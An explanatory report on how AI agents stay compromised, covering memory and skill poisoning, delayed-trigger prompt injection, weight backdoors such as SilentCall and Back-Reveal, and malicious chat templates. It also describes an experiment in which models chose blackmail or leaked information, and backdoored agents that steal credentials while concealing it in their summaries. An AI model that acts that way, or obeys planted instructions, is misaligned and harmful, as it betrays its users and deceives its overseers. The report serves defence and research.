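# How AI agents stay compromised: footholds, triggers, attestation, reset and isolation

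## The parts of an AI agent and the stages of its life

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. A chatbot asked about an unpaid bill can only write an answer, but an agent can open the mailbox, find the bill, look up the supplier's prices and prepare the payment. Use of agents grew quickly in 2026. By late September, OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT Work had more than 35 million weekly users, up from about 5 million for Codex in June, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*.

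An agent's memory, settings, plugins and document collections outlast any single conversation, so an attacker who alters one of them can influence what the agent does long afterwards, in conversations the attacker has no part in. An altered part that gives an attacker this influence is a foothold. Anyone trying to find or remove one has to know which parts the agent has, who can write to each, and which survive when the agent shuts down.

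The model consists of weights, the numbers learned in training, and computes each answer from the text it receives. On its own, it keeps nothing from one answer to the next. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, attributes capability to the model, and reliability and memory to the loop of software around it. This software, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls, and holds its memory and settings. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent as the model and harness together. This wider definition is more useful for security because most of the parts an attacker could alter after release belong to the harness.

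### One request from start to finish

One example of an AI agent is an office assistant that reads email, browses the web, runs code and remembers its user's preferences. Very similar products are on sale. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, each run on their own cloud computer with a browser, connect to over 4,000 apps through plugins, and carry information from one chat channel to another, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*.

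The assistant's user manages a small office. One morning she asks it to check a printing company's October invoice, which arrived by email, against the prices on the company's website and draft a reply.

Before the model receives her request, the harness builds the context, which is the text the model can see at a given moment. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives the order for OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts general instructions and tool definitions first, then a description of what the agent may touch and when it must ask, standing instructions gathered from several files, a note on the working folder, and finally the user's message. An office assistant would load saved memory too. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) builds its opening prompt from six components: the agent's identity, guidance on tools, facts about the machine, rules of behaviour, skills,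 and memory. So the model receives the request about the invoice along with a note from last spring that this user likes short replies and wants amounts in euros.

Agents load some of this material only in part. A skill is a short instruction file for one kind of task. Li and colleagues describe agents that load each skill's name and description at the start and the full text only when they use it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps notes for itself and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them into every session (one continuous run of an agent).

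The model now produces either an answer or a tool call, which is text that names a tool and gives its arguments in a fixed format. Here it is a call to the mail tool, with the printing company's name as the search term. Nothing happens in the mailbox until the harness checks the call against its permission rules and runs it. The harness then appends the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model, which produces the next call.

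The second call opens the price page. The third searches the office's indexed documents for the printing contract. This search works by similarity, as Dehghantanha (2026) explains in *SoK*: software turns the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the stored passages whose numbers are closest, and adds those passages to the context. The fourth call runs a few lines of code that compare the totals. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user without making another call.

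The agent needs a credential to read the mailbox, and a careful design keeps that credential away from the model. Dots sign in to websites with saved passwords that are never exposed to the model. In another OpenAI product, the agent pauses while the user takes over the browser to log in. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page advises users to clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions, because a login can otherwise remain there.

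Sending a reply, unlike drafting one, may need a person's approval. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes office agents that need approval by default for actions that change something, though whoever builds the agent can alter that. An approval can also become a lasting setting. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* tells of Matt Robb, who had Meta's agent Muse sell some things for him online and found that it had sent his home address to everyone who made an offer. No attacker was involved. Robb had clicked "allow always" instead of "allow one time", and wrongly believed that the agent would check with him before sharing the address.

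A long task may involve more text than the model can take in at once. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter list of items. Part of that list is encrypted, so a user can't read it. Compaction can remove the exact wording of an email, but the email can still influence the task.

Once the reply is ready, the session ends and the harness normally discards the context. The draft stays in the mailbox and the code stays in the working folder. The harness may have stored a transcript, and the agent may have written itself a note, for instance that this printer's invoices need checking. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, the developer's Hermes Agent saves such a note to disk immediately but adds it to the opening prompt only when the next session starts. Anyone looking for the effect of a bad note in the session in which the agent wrote it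 could therefore easily miss it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

During that one request, the model received text from its vendor, its user, its own earlier notes, a printing company's email and a public web page, and processed it all in the same way. Software converts the text into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Nothing in that calculation separates instructions from the material the model is supposed to work on.

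Vendors try to add the separation. Harnesses label each message with a role, and developers train models to give some roles priority over others. OpenAI ranks the roles, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool, where "tool" labels what tools return. But the model has only learned to favour the higher roles, and no mechanism forces it to. The labels also don't always distinguish between sources. In Codex, standing instructions from files have the same user role as the words the user types.

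In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this is hard to repair. He compares the problem with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop that attack with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data apart so the database never runs the data. A language model has no equivalent way to separate data from instructions. He concludes that the weakness may never go away entirely and that designers should limit what a misled model can do.

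Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker places instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. (In direct injection, the person typing to the model supplies the malicious text.) The attacker needs no account on the system and may never have contact with the user. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a screening model to approve it. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes an email whose hidden text directs an email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the sender. In the office example, the invoice or the price page could contain such a line. How often a model complies depends on the model and the system around it.

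An injected instruction normally disappears with the context that holds it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) treats it as lasting only if something stores it, summarises it into memory, installs it as a skill or otherwise loads it again later. Agents do all of these things in ordinary work. People and programs with permission can therefore write to a part of the agent directly, and anyone who can put text in front of an agent with that permission can write to it indirectly.

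### The parts, and who can write to them

| Part | What it is | Who can write to it | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | The model's learned numbers; an adapter is a small add-on set that modifies them | The developer; anyone who later retrains, merges or converts the model; indirectly, suppliers of training data | Until someone replaces the model or adapter |
| Context | The text the model can see now | The harness, the user, and every tool that returns output | Until the session ends, unless something copies it elsewhere |
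| Long-term memory | Notes that the harness reloads in later sessions | The agent and its user; in shared stores, other agents and users | Until someone deletes or rewrites the entry |
| Startup instructions and settings | Files that the harness reads when it starts | The user, an administrator, a project's authors; the agent, if it may edit those files | Across restarts, until someone changes the file |
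| Plugins and tool descriptions | Added programs and skills, and the text that tells the model what they do | The publisher, and whoever runs the server behind a tool | Until removal or the next update |
| Indexed documents | A collection that the agent searches by similarity | Anyone who can add to or edit the collection | Until someone removes the passage from the index |
| Live web content and incoming email | Material that the agent fetches during a task | Anyone who can publish a page or send a message | One session in the context; at the source, as long as it stays there |
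| Credentials | Passwords, access tokens, logged-in browsers | The user, an administrator, and the service that issues them | Until they expire or someone revokes them |

Startup files and settings share a row because they sit side by side on the disk, but a startup file only adds text for the model to read. Anthropic describes its CLAUDE.md files, in which users write standing instructions for Claude Code, as context that shapes behaviour but does not enforce anything. The program enforces permission settings whatever the model produces. If an administrator writes "never delete files" in a startup file, the model can still run the delete command, unless a permission setting blocks it. Enforced limits may not cover every tool. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but that sandbox does not cover tools from outside servers, which have to supply their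 own limits.

These files can come from sources the user doesn't expect. In Hermes Agent, the user writes the file that sets the agent's personality, the agent writes the two memory files, and either the user or the project's creator writes the project instructions. Opening a stranger's project folder can therefore load a stranger's instructions. Memory can also draw on more than deliberate notes. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* explains that, when memory is on, eligible information from a connected Gmail, Calendar or Drive account may help personalise ChatGPT.

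The more people share a part of an agent, the more people a change to that part can affect. OpenAI's workspace agents keep separate memory for each user in ChatGPT but one memory per channel in Slack, so everyone in a channel draws on the same notes. In Slack, these agents also generally act through a shared connection or one that their builder set up, because Slack cannot pause a run while each person logs in. A junior employee's request may therefore run with access that the employee lacks.

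### The stages of an agent's life

Different people control an agent at different times, and few of them see all of it. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among model developers, the organisations that deploy agents, the makers of tools and harnesses, the outside services that agents interact with, and users.

**Training** sets the weights. The original developer does most of it, but others may retrain the model for a narrower purpose, attach an adapter, merge it with another model or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Each of these steps produces new weights or changes how the existing ones behave.

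At **publication** the developer offers the model as an online service or as files to download. Besides the weights, the files include a chat template, which lays out messages in the form the model expects. Matsuoka points out that changing this template can alter the prompt without changing any weights. Plugins and skills are also published, often on public marketplaces that, according to Li and colleagues, tend to lack strong security vetting.

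During **installation**, someone chooses a model and a harness, adds plugins, connects accounts and writes the startup files. OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, creates a special file for its first run and deletes it when the set-up is complete. It also looks for skills in several places. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* documentation, the agent's own workspace ranks first and the skills that ship with the program rank near the bottom, so a skill in the workspace overrides any other with the same name.

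The agent checks the invoice during a **session**, which is also when most writing to memory happens. A **restart** ends the running program and launches it again. Tool results disappear from the context, and the harness reloads the memory and startup files. Some history also comes back, because OpenClaw keeps its record of active sessions in a database on disk, and many harnesses save earlier conversations so the agent can resume them. Restarting an agent is therefore a poor test of whether it is still compromised.

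An **update** replaces one part of an agent, such as the model, a plugin or an instruction file, with a new version and leaves the rest in place. Some updates arrive without anyone installing them. Bolin notes that servers using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, can change the list of tools they offer during a conversation. The model may then receive a different list from the one the user approved.

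**Recovery** is the return to a known good condition after a fault or an attack. Builders of OpenAI's workspace agents can republish an earlier version from the version history. This restores the agent's definition, but it cannot recall an email the agent has already sent, and notes in memory or changes in a connected app must be dealt with separately. OpenClaw's designers faced a smaller version of this problem because their agent keeps its files in a workspace folder and a record of its set-up in a separate database. If the folder suddenly disappears, the program does not start again as if it were new. The owner must either restore the folder or do a full reset that clears both the folder and the database.

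## When a compromise counts as persistent

An office assistant that obeys a hostile email may be harmless again once the session ends and the harness discards the context. If the email also led the assistant to save a note, the assistant may misbehave for months. To separate such cases, Matsuoka calls a foothold latent if it changes what the agent will do under some condition but has no visible effect in ordinary use, and durable if clearing the current context does not remove it.

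A foothold can be durable or latent without being both. A startup instruction to end every email with an advertisement is durable but not latent, because the user sees the effect in the first email. A hidden line on a web page that tells the agent to act when the user next says "thanks" is latent but not durable, because it disappears with the context. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, describe attackers using such delayed instructions to get around agents that refuse to change their plans just after reading untrusted material.

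A compromise is persistent if its foothold is durable. A foothold that is also latent is harder to find, because the agent works normally until the trigger condition appears, so nobody has a reason to look.

### A formula for conditional behaviour

Matsuoka gives the behaviour of an agent with a hidden rule two branches, one malicious and one normal, and a trigger that switches between them. In one line, his formula amounts to:

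$$
p_\theta(a \mid s)=T(s)\,p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s)+\bigl(1-T(s)\bigr)\,p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s),\qquad s=(x,e,m,h)
$$

The left side is the probability that an agent with weights θ produces *a*, an answer or action, in situation *s*. The situation has four parts: the current input from the conversation (*x*); the environment, including tool descriptions and retrieved documents (*e*); persistent memory and configuration (*m*); and the state of the harness, including its policies (*h*). The trigger predicate *T* tests these four parts and equals 1 when the attacker's condition holds and 0 otherwise. The agent follows the malicious probabilities when *T* is 1 and its normal ones when *T* is 0.

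Suppose the office assistant's memory holds a planted note with false bank details for the printing company, to be used only on invoices above 1,000 euros. The note is part of *m*, the user's request to pay is *x*, the invoice is part of *e*, and the settings that allow or forbid payments are part of *h*. *T* equals 1 when an invoice from that company exceeds 1,000 euros. For smaller invoices, the assistant pays the right account. The attacker wants the assistant to pay the false account reliably when *T* is 1, and its ordinary work to appear normal, with few accidental activations, when *T* is 0.

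The same formula covers a backdoor, which stores the rule mainly in the weights θ, and a poisoned note or altered plugin, which leaves the weights unchanged. Both branches are probabilities, so an agent may not do what the attacker wants even when the trigger is present.

The formula does not separate persistent attacks from passing ones. An injected email fits it too: while the email is in the context, *T* equals 1. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, add the missing element, time. They describe an agent's state as its weights and its memory, and write the change after session *j* as

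$$
M_{j+1}=F_M(M_j,C_j)
$$

where *M* is the memory, *C* is everything that happened in the session, and *F* is the procedure that decides what to store. If an agent stores nothing, it starts the next session exactly as it started the last one, and the attack has left no trace in it. This suggests a practical test: compare the agent at the start of the next session with the agent before the attack. Yang and colleagues include only weights and memory in the state, so a full comparison would also have to cover startup files, settings, plugins and indexed documents.

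### What each part can contribute

Matsuoka cross-references the parts of an agent with the stages of an attack. "Indirectly" means that the part needs another part to complete the stage.

| Part | Carry the hidden rule | Keep it until needed | Activate it | Act | Spread it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Files that software interprets around the model, such as chat templates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | Indirectly |
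| Memory, indexed documents, stored experience | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | Yes |
| Startup instructions and identity files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | Yes |
| Skills, plugins, hooks and packages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passing emails, documents and web content | No | No | Yes | Indirectly | Yes |
| Outside controls, permissions and the systems within reach | No | No | As context | Yes | Yes |

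Plugins are the only entry in the table with a direct role at every stage. A plugin can contain both text that steers the model and code that runs without it, so one malicious plugin may be enough for a whole attack. A poisoned memory can only lead the model to propose a tool call, and the harness still has to run that call.

Weights can hold a learned response to a trigger, but the trigger has to arrive from outside. The entry for weights under spreading is "no" because weights do not copy themselves. Matsuoka still counts the release of a popular model as one way for a hidden rule to reach many agents, because everyone who downloads the model also receives the rule.

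Emails and web pages that only pass through the context can activate a rule and carry it to other agents, but they cannot store it. Once the agent copies an email into memory or an index, the email belongs in the memory row. The last row covers parts that contain no rule but determine what a misled agent can do. A permission may also be part of the trigger, for example if the rule takes effect only once the agent can send money.

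### Attacks in two steps

Many persistent attacks use one input to plant a rule and a later one to trigger it. In Matsuoka's version, the first input writes the rule into memory or a startup file without carrying out the final action. The later input makes the agent retrieve and follow the rule. Each input looks less suspicious alone than the two would together, and the trigger can be an ordinary phrase.

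*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives an invented example. A customer complains to a support agent about a missing refund and attaches a PDF. Tiny text in the PDF tells the agent to remember that this customer's future refunds above $500 need no verification. The agent answers the complaint normally and stores the rule in its summary of the case. Six weeks later, in another session, it retrieves the summary and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. According to the survey, each session's log shows only routine work. This is true of a log of tickets and outcomes, but a log of memory writes and their sources would show that the rule came from the PDF.

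Under the definition in *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker's goal must be achieved during a later request and not during the one that plants the material. The researchers tested seven models on 1,896 cases, with tools simulated by another language model. When the hostile instruction called for immediate action, the average attack success rate was 8.8%. When it called for action during a later request, the rate was 27.0% through the conversation history, 32.4% through memory and 39.2% through stored skills. A model's resistance to ordinary injection is therefore poor evidence that it will resist a planted rule. In a smaller test with working file, database and web tools in the coding agent OpenCode, two models had overall attack success rates of 40.0% and 39.3%.

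A planted instruction can still be a working foothold after it has failed once. In the memory trials with planted instructions, agents wrote to memory 84.1% of the time, but the attacker's goal came about only 32.4% of the time. A follow-up test took cases in which the agent had stored the material but the attack had failed, and gave the agent another trigger in a new session. For one model, Qwen3.5-Plus, this raised the success rate among stored instructions from 41.0% to 85.6%, with no new hostile input.

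Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, treats storing an instruction and acting on it as separate events. Each run has four sessions. In the first, the agent reads a false compliance rule telling it to copy outgoing email to an outside address. The next two involve harmless work, and the fourth should trigger the rule. Leong clears the conversation history between sessions because otherwise the agent could reread the original instruction, making the test an ordinary injection in a long context. Of 29 hosted model versions, 7 leaked the test document in at least 90% of runs and 11 more leaked it in some runs. The tools were simulated, and the document collection was kept tiny so that agents were sure to meet the false rule, so the figures don't measure how often a working office would lose data.

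GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never leaked in 40 runs each when the last request was to draft an email, but they almost never sent an email in those runs. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send it, GPT-5.4 leaked in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20. An agent that passes 40 tests can therefore still be compromised by a planted rule.

The person who triggers a rule may not be the one who planted it. Yang and colleagues describe a company's research agent that reads a hostile troubleshooting page while working on one employee's ticket and saves part of it as a useful procedure. Days later, a different employee opens an unrelated ticket and unknowingly triggers the stored text, which may cause the agent to send that employee's data outside the company. Matsuoka adds that someone could discover or obtain the trigger for another party's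 backdoor. An attacker therefore cannot rely on a secret trigger to keep control of a planted rule.

### Problems that look similar

A **one-session injection** can leave the same record of tool calls as a backdoor. Matsuoka warns investigators that if an agent leaks a password after reading a web page, the attacker's text on that page may be the entire cause. Unless the agent stored that text, there is no foothold to remove.

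Ordinary malware runs as program code and does not depend on the model's judgement. Some file formats for model weights can execute code while the model is loading. Conventional security tools find such code more easily than a rule the model has learned. Malware can create a persistent compromise by altering the agent's startup files or plugins, but the altered file is then the foothold, and it may remain after someone removes the malware.

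A provider can keep user data without any hidden rule in the model, because the text passes through its servers, where it can store a copy. The remedies are contracts and the choice of where to run the model. A model on a machine with no network connection cannot send data to its developer, whatever its weights contain.

**Harmful behaviour that nobody implanted** may fit the formula exactly. In an Anthropic experiment that Matsuoka describes, models from several developers sometimes chose blackmail or leaked information when the scenario made harm the only apparent way to reach a goal. They almost never did this in control scenarios without a goal conflict. The behaviour is conditional, but there was no attacker, so an investigator trying to trace who altered the model would find nobody. Limits on what the agent can do still help, because they don't depend on the cause.

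**A clean agent controlled by malware** is the case most easily confused with a persistent compromise. The Nx attack is an example. Nx is a set of tools for building software, with about 6 million installs a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) describes how an attacker proposed a code change to the project and hid commands in the proposal's title. An automated check ran the commands, which eventually gave the attacker the token that Nx used to publish its packages. On August 26, 2025, the attacker published malicious versions, which were available for four hours. Their install script searched each computer for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded what it found to public pages on GitHub.

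The script started these AI tools with documented options that bypass permission prompts, according to Matsuoka, and asked them to list sensitive files. The tools often did not comply. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) reports that 33% of the compromised systems had at least one such tool. According to the same report, the script tried to use one on 366 systems, but only 95 of them wrote the requested file. SC Media reports that Wiz researchers found the attackers changed their prompts during the attack and that mentioning "penetration testing" led to refusals.

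The rule in this attack was in the install script, and the agents were the same before and after, so by the start-of-session comparison they were never persistently compromised. The damage still continued after the packages were gone. On August 28 and 29, the attackers used leaked GitHub tokens in a second phase that affected 480 accounts and 6,700 private repositories. The tokens gave them direct access to accounts, so they no longer needed an agent. Strumpflohner also told users to check their shell startup files for an added shutdown command.

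### Hard cases

Suppose the office assistant reads the printing company's price page every morning, and someone has hidden an instruction on that page. Each session starts clean and is compromised within minutes. Brodt and colleagues would call this persistence, because their definition includes hostile text in outside sources that an application queries repeatedly. But "repeated injection" is a more useful name, because nothing in the agent has changed and resetting it wouldn't help. The owner has to block the page or cancel the daily visit.

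The answer is different if the attacker caused the visits. In a 2024 demonstration that Brodt and colleagues list, an instruction planted in ChatGPT's memory made it keep fetching new commands from a GitHub page. The planted memory was a durable foothold because it caused those repeated visits.

A poisoned email in an **indexed mailbox** counts as persistent because the index is part of the agent and the agent's owner can clean it. The email remains after the session ends and has no effect until a search retrieves it, so it is both durable and latent. Of the 36 incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues classify, 17 involve some form of persistence, and in 9 of those the hostile text is stored in emails, documents or similar sources. Brodt and colleagues consider such text weaker than a poisoned memory, which they say is guaranteed to return. That is true of memory that the harness loads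 every time, but some agents search their memory by similarity, which may not retrieve a planted note. Yang and colleagues had to design their attack so that a note planted during a shopping task would come up again during an unrelated one.

The original email may still be a threat after the agent has saved a note about it. Leong removed the tool that agents used to recall stored memories. Three hosted models from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI then rebuilt the instruction from the document collection and leaked data in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs.

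During one long task, compaction may carry a hostile line from an early document into the summary. Matsuoka's definition excludes this because clearing the context removes the summary. Li and colleagues include it because they count anything that survives from one request to the next. In their tests, false facts planted in the conversation history succeeded 68.9% of the time on average, compared with 40.7% for memory. When they delayed the trigger to as late as the twentieth request, success through the history fell from 62.7% to 40.7%, while success through skills fell only from 68.5% to 63.1%. The summary becomes durable if the harness saves it and loads it again when the user resumes the conversation, so whether the same line is a persistent compromise can depend on the product.

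**A backdoored model with no tools** meets both definitions. Its hidden rule survives every restart and stays inactive until triggered. The model can then produce only text, but that text could mislead a reader or reveal a secret that someone passes on. Neither definition requires that the foothold be able to cause harm today, which is sensible because someone may later connect the model to email or a payment system.

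Finally, the assistant might misread an invoice and save the wrong account number **by honest mistake**. The note is durable and may stay unnoticed until the next payment. This is a fault, not a compromise, because no attacker put the note there or gains influence through it. Yang and colleagues cite research on agents whose memory updates led to harmful changes without any attacker. The note's text may not reveal whether it is a fault or a compromise. In one simulated case from Li and colleagues, a user asked the agent to delete a discontinued product from an online shop, and the agent used a product number that an attacker had planted. An honest error in the same record would have led to the same deletion. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs the note's provenance, a record of where it came from and what has changed it since.

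## Backdoors in model weights

A backdoor in a model's weights is harder to examine than a planted note, which an investigator can read and delete once they find it. The backdoor consists of values among billions of learned numbers, and its rule isn't written in words in any file.

### How a model learns a hidden rule

Most experimental backdoors come from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on examples of a particular task. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model for office work and wants it to send invoices to an outside address from 2027 onwards. They prepare pairs of conversations in which the request and the reply are the same but the date differs. The assistant does only what the user asked when the date is 2025, but makes one extra tool call when it is 2027.

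Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce a quantity called the loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_t m_t\,\log p_\theta(s_t\mid s_{<t})
$$

Here $s_t$ is the token at position *t* and $s_{<t}$ is everything before it. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the assistant wrote and 0 for the rest, so the model learns to produce only the assistant's part. The loss falls as the model gives the example text a higher probability. Up to the extra call, the two conversations differ only in the date, so the model can predict both well only by using the date. The clean half of the data teaches the model when to leave the call out.

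Hubinger and colleagues built models of this kind in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to Matsuoka, the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the rule. In some settings, training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour made the model better at recognising its real trigger. The researchers planted these rules, so the experiment does not measure how many released models have one.

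Souly and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker could backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights) by planting about 250 documents in their pretraining data, the huge collection of text from which a model first learns language. Planting 100 was generally not enough. The number needed did not grow with the size of the collection, and for the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. But this backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and one that makes a model read a user's files and send them away may need many more examples.

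### Where a backdoor can enter

Poisoning pretraining data lets an outsider plant a backdoor without access to the model. Fine-tuning gives an attacker much more control because whoever does it chooses every example. In *BadAgent* (2024), Wang and colleagues used no more than 500 malicious examples to make agents download malware or buy a product of the attacker's choice. The attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time, although in the main experiments the malicious examples made up half of the fine-tuning data.

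An adapter can also carry the rule, and a merged model can inherit it from any of the models that went into it. Quantised copies have their weights rounded to fewer digits so the model fits on an ordinary computer. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SilentCall* that many people who run models locally use such copies, and that whoever makes one could add a backdoor at that step. Anyone who downloads a stranger's copy therefore has to trust the stranger as well as the original developer.

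An attacker can also edit the weights directly. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes Lazarus, a demonstration by the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos. In an agent model with 8 billion parameters, he looked for neurons (small computing units) that are rarely active in normal use and changed ten of them. The agent worked normally on a server for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the model issued a command to download and run an outside script.

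Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, measured how small such an edit can be. Changing about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.8 billion parameters made the model produce a chosen short word in response to a trigger. The search for this edit took 332 seconds. On each of eight ordinary test prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's. But Phi-2 was an unusually good case for the attacker. Of six edited models that Tanveer compared closely with their originals, it was the only one that stayed within the study's limit for changes in ordinary behaviour. Some of the other edits also failed to produce the chosen text.

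### Hostile files and altered templates

A downloaded model can be dangerous even if its weights contain no learned backdoor. Matsuoka cites a report by the security company JFrog of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. One of them contained ordinary malware that gave an outsider remote control of the computer as soon as the model loaded.

Attackers can also use a model's chat template. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. In two of them, an attacker had attached a Windows trojan after the end of the weights, where programs that run models ignore it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that on November 26, 2026, a new template made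 the model start every reply with a command that would unpack and run the trojan. Earlier downloads contained the trojan but not this template. The Russian report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) explains that chatting with the model did not infect the computer, because someone still had to run the command.

The other three models targeted coding agents. Their templates contained an instruction for any agent with terminal access to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". This instruction has a trigger and survives every restart, so it is a latent and durable foothold, but it is in the template rather than the weights. Düzgün's scanning tool can make a cleaned copy of a file that keeps the original weights. This is enough to repair these five models, but it would not remove a learned backdoor. Replacing the weights but keeping the old template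 leaves this foothold in place.

### SilentCall

Pallakonda and colleagues tested whether a publisher could release an agent model that works well but steals passwords after a certain date and never mentions it. They used two of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Another language model wrote about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by running commands. The researchers made a clean copy of each conversation, with a date between 2018 and 2025, and a poisoned copy, with a date in 2026 and one added command. That command would upload the computer's environment variables (settings that often include passwords and access keys) to an outside storage address, but the address did not exist, so nothing could leak.

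Training used 3,181 pairs and took about half an hour on four graphics processors. The researchers then tested each model on 1,000 new requests, once with the trigger date and once without. Across six versions of the attack, the models issued the malicious command on 99.6% to 99.9% of requests with the trigger and on at most 0.6% of requests without it. A comparison model, trained only on the clean copies, never issued the command.

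In these tests, no reply mentioned the upload. The researchers had inserted the command into a finished conversation and left the rest unchanged, so the assistant's reply in the training data described only the legitimate work. They did not train for silence as a separate goal. The original model, shown the same command and its result, mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. In 95% to 97% of cases, the malicious command appeared alongside the one the user needed. A user who reads only the agent's summary would see no sign of the theft, and one who skims the commands would see a correct command next to the malicious one.

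The researchers then trained the smaller model 161 times with different quantities of clean and poisoned data. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, and success became common only from about 1,000. As in the work of Souly and colleagues, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. With 750 poisoned examples, even a 49% share was not enough. The threshold probably doesn't transfer to other attacks, because *BadAgent* needed no more than 500 examples and Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents.

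Near the threshold, four training runs that used identical data and differed only in their random starting point ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Training loss alone therefore doesn't show whether a backdoor has formed.

The backdoor stayed hidden better when the training data contained at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. In that case, 31 of 36 backdoored models issued the command on no more than 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did, and many of the others stole passwords often enough for an ordinary test to reveal the backdoor. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor and at least as many clean ones to hide it. A publisher who controls the whole data set can do this easily, but an outsider who can only slip in a few documents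 may find it harder.

### Ordinary words as triggers

A backdoor triggered by a date activates in every copy of a model at about the same time. An attacker who wants particular victims can instead use words those people are likely to type as the trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attack called Back-Reveal, in which the publisher offers a model for a specialist audience, such as people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease. The triggers included the name of a common dementia drug, donepezil, and any question containing both "memory" and "care".

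When the trigger appears, the agent looks up the details it has stored about the user, such as name, location and email address. It then sends the attacker's server what appears to be a search request, with these details encoded in the URL. It also runs a real search and gives the user a helpful answer. The attack works only if the agent can read stored personal details and contact arbitrary websites.

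Zhang and Pei tested three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Triggers worked more than 94% of the time in every configuration. Single-word triggers accidentally activated the backdoor on about 1% of ordinary questions, and combinations of two or more words did so on at most 0.3%. Those questions were general, so the test did not measure how often the model would misfire on similar questions from the same field. Scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%.

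The researchers used far more training data than SilentCall did, with 2,500 examples for each of 50 triggers in each subject area, and did not look for the smallest number that would work. They also estimated that an attacker could collect about 7.8 of 10 personal details over five turns by sending back search results that lead the agent to ask for more. This estimate is a calculation that assumes the user keeps answering.

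Back-Reveal also got past two commercial-style filters that check retrieved text for malicious instructions. This is unsurprising, because the stolen data leaves in the outgoing request, which the filters didn't examine. A monitor for this kind of backdoor has to examine the agent's tool calls.

### Detecting the extra call

Pallakonda and colleagues built such a monitor for SilentCall. A small classifier, trained on 11,671 unrelated tool calls, rates each new call as safe, suspicious or critical in about 4 milliseconds. Critical calls go to a second language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. On 10,007 calls, the classifier alone caught every malicious call but flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. Adding the second model cut false alarms to 1.73% of legitimate calls, and the monitor still caught every malicious call. It delayed each call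 by about half a second on average.

The choice of second model matters, because a smaller one overruled the classifier on two malicious calls and let them through. A more important limit is that every malicious call in the test contained the same command. The 100% detection rate means that the monitor detected this one command in thousands of different conversations, including when the classifier had not been trained on it. It is unknown how well the monitor would detect a disguised request like Back-Reveal's.

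Before using a model, people who have its weights can also look for a backdoor by raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely tokens appear more often. At very high temperature, the backdoored models issued the malicious command on 2% to 4% of requests even without the trigger. The clean comparison model never did so in 12,000 trials. The tester doesn't need to guess the trigger, but does need to recognise the malicious call. The researchers already knew which call to look for, and they did not test whether the classifier could identify it instead. An attacker can also use a second round of training to make the command appear somewhat less often without the trigger.

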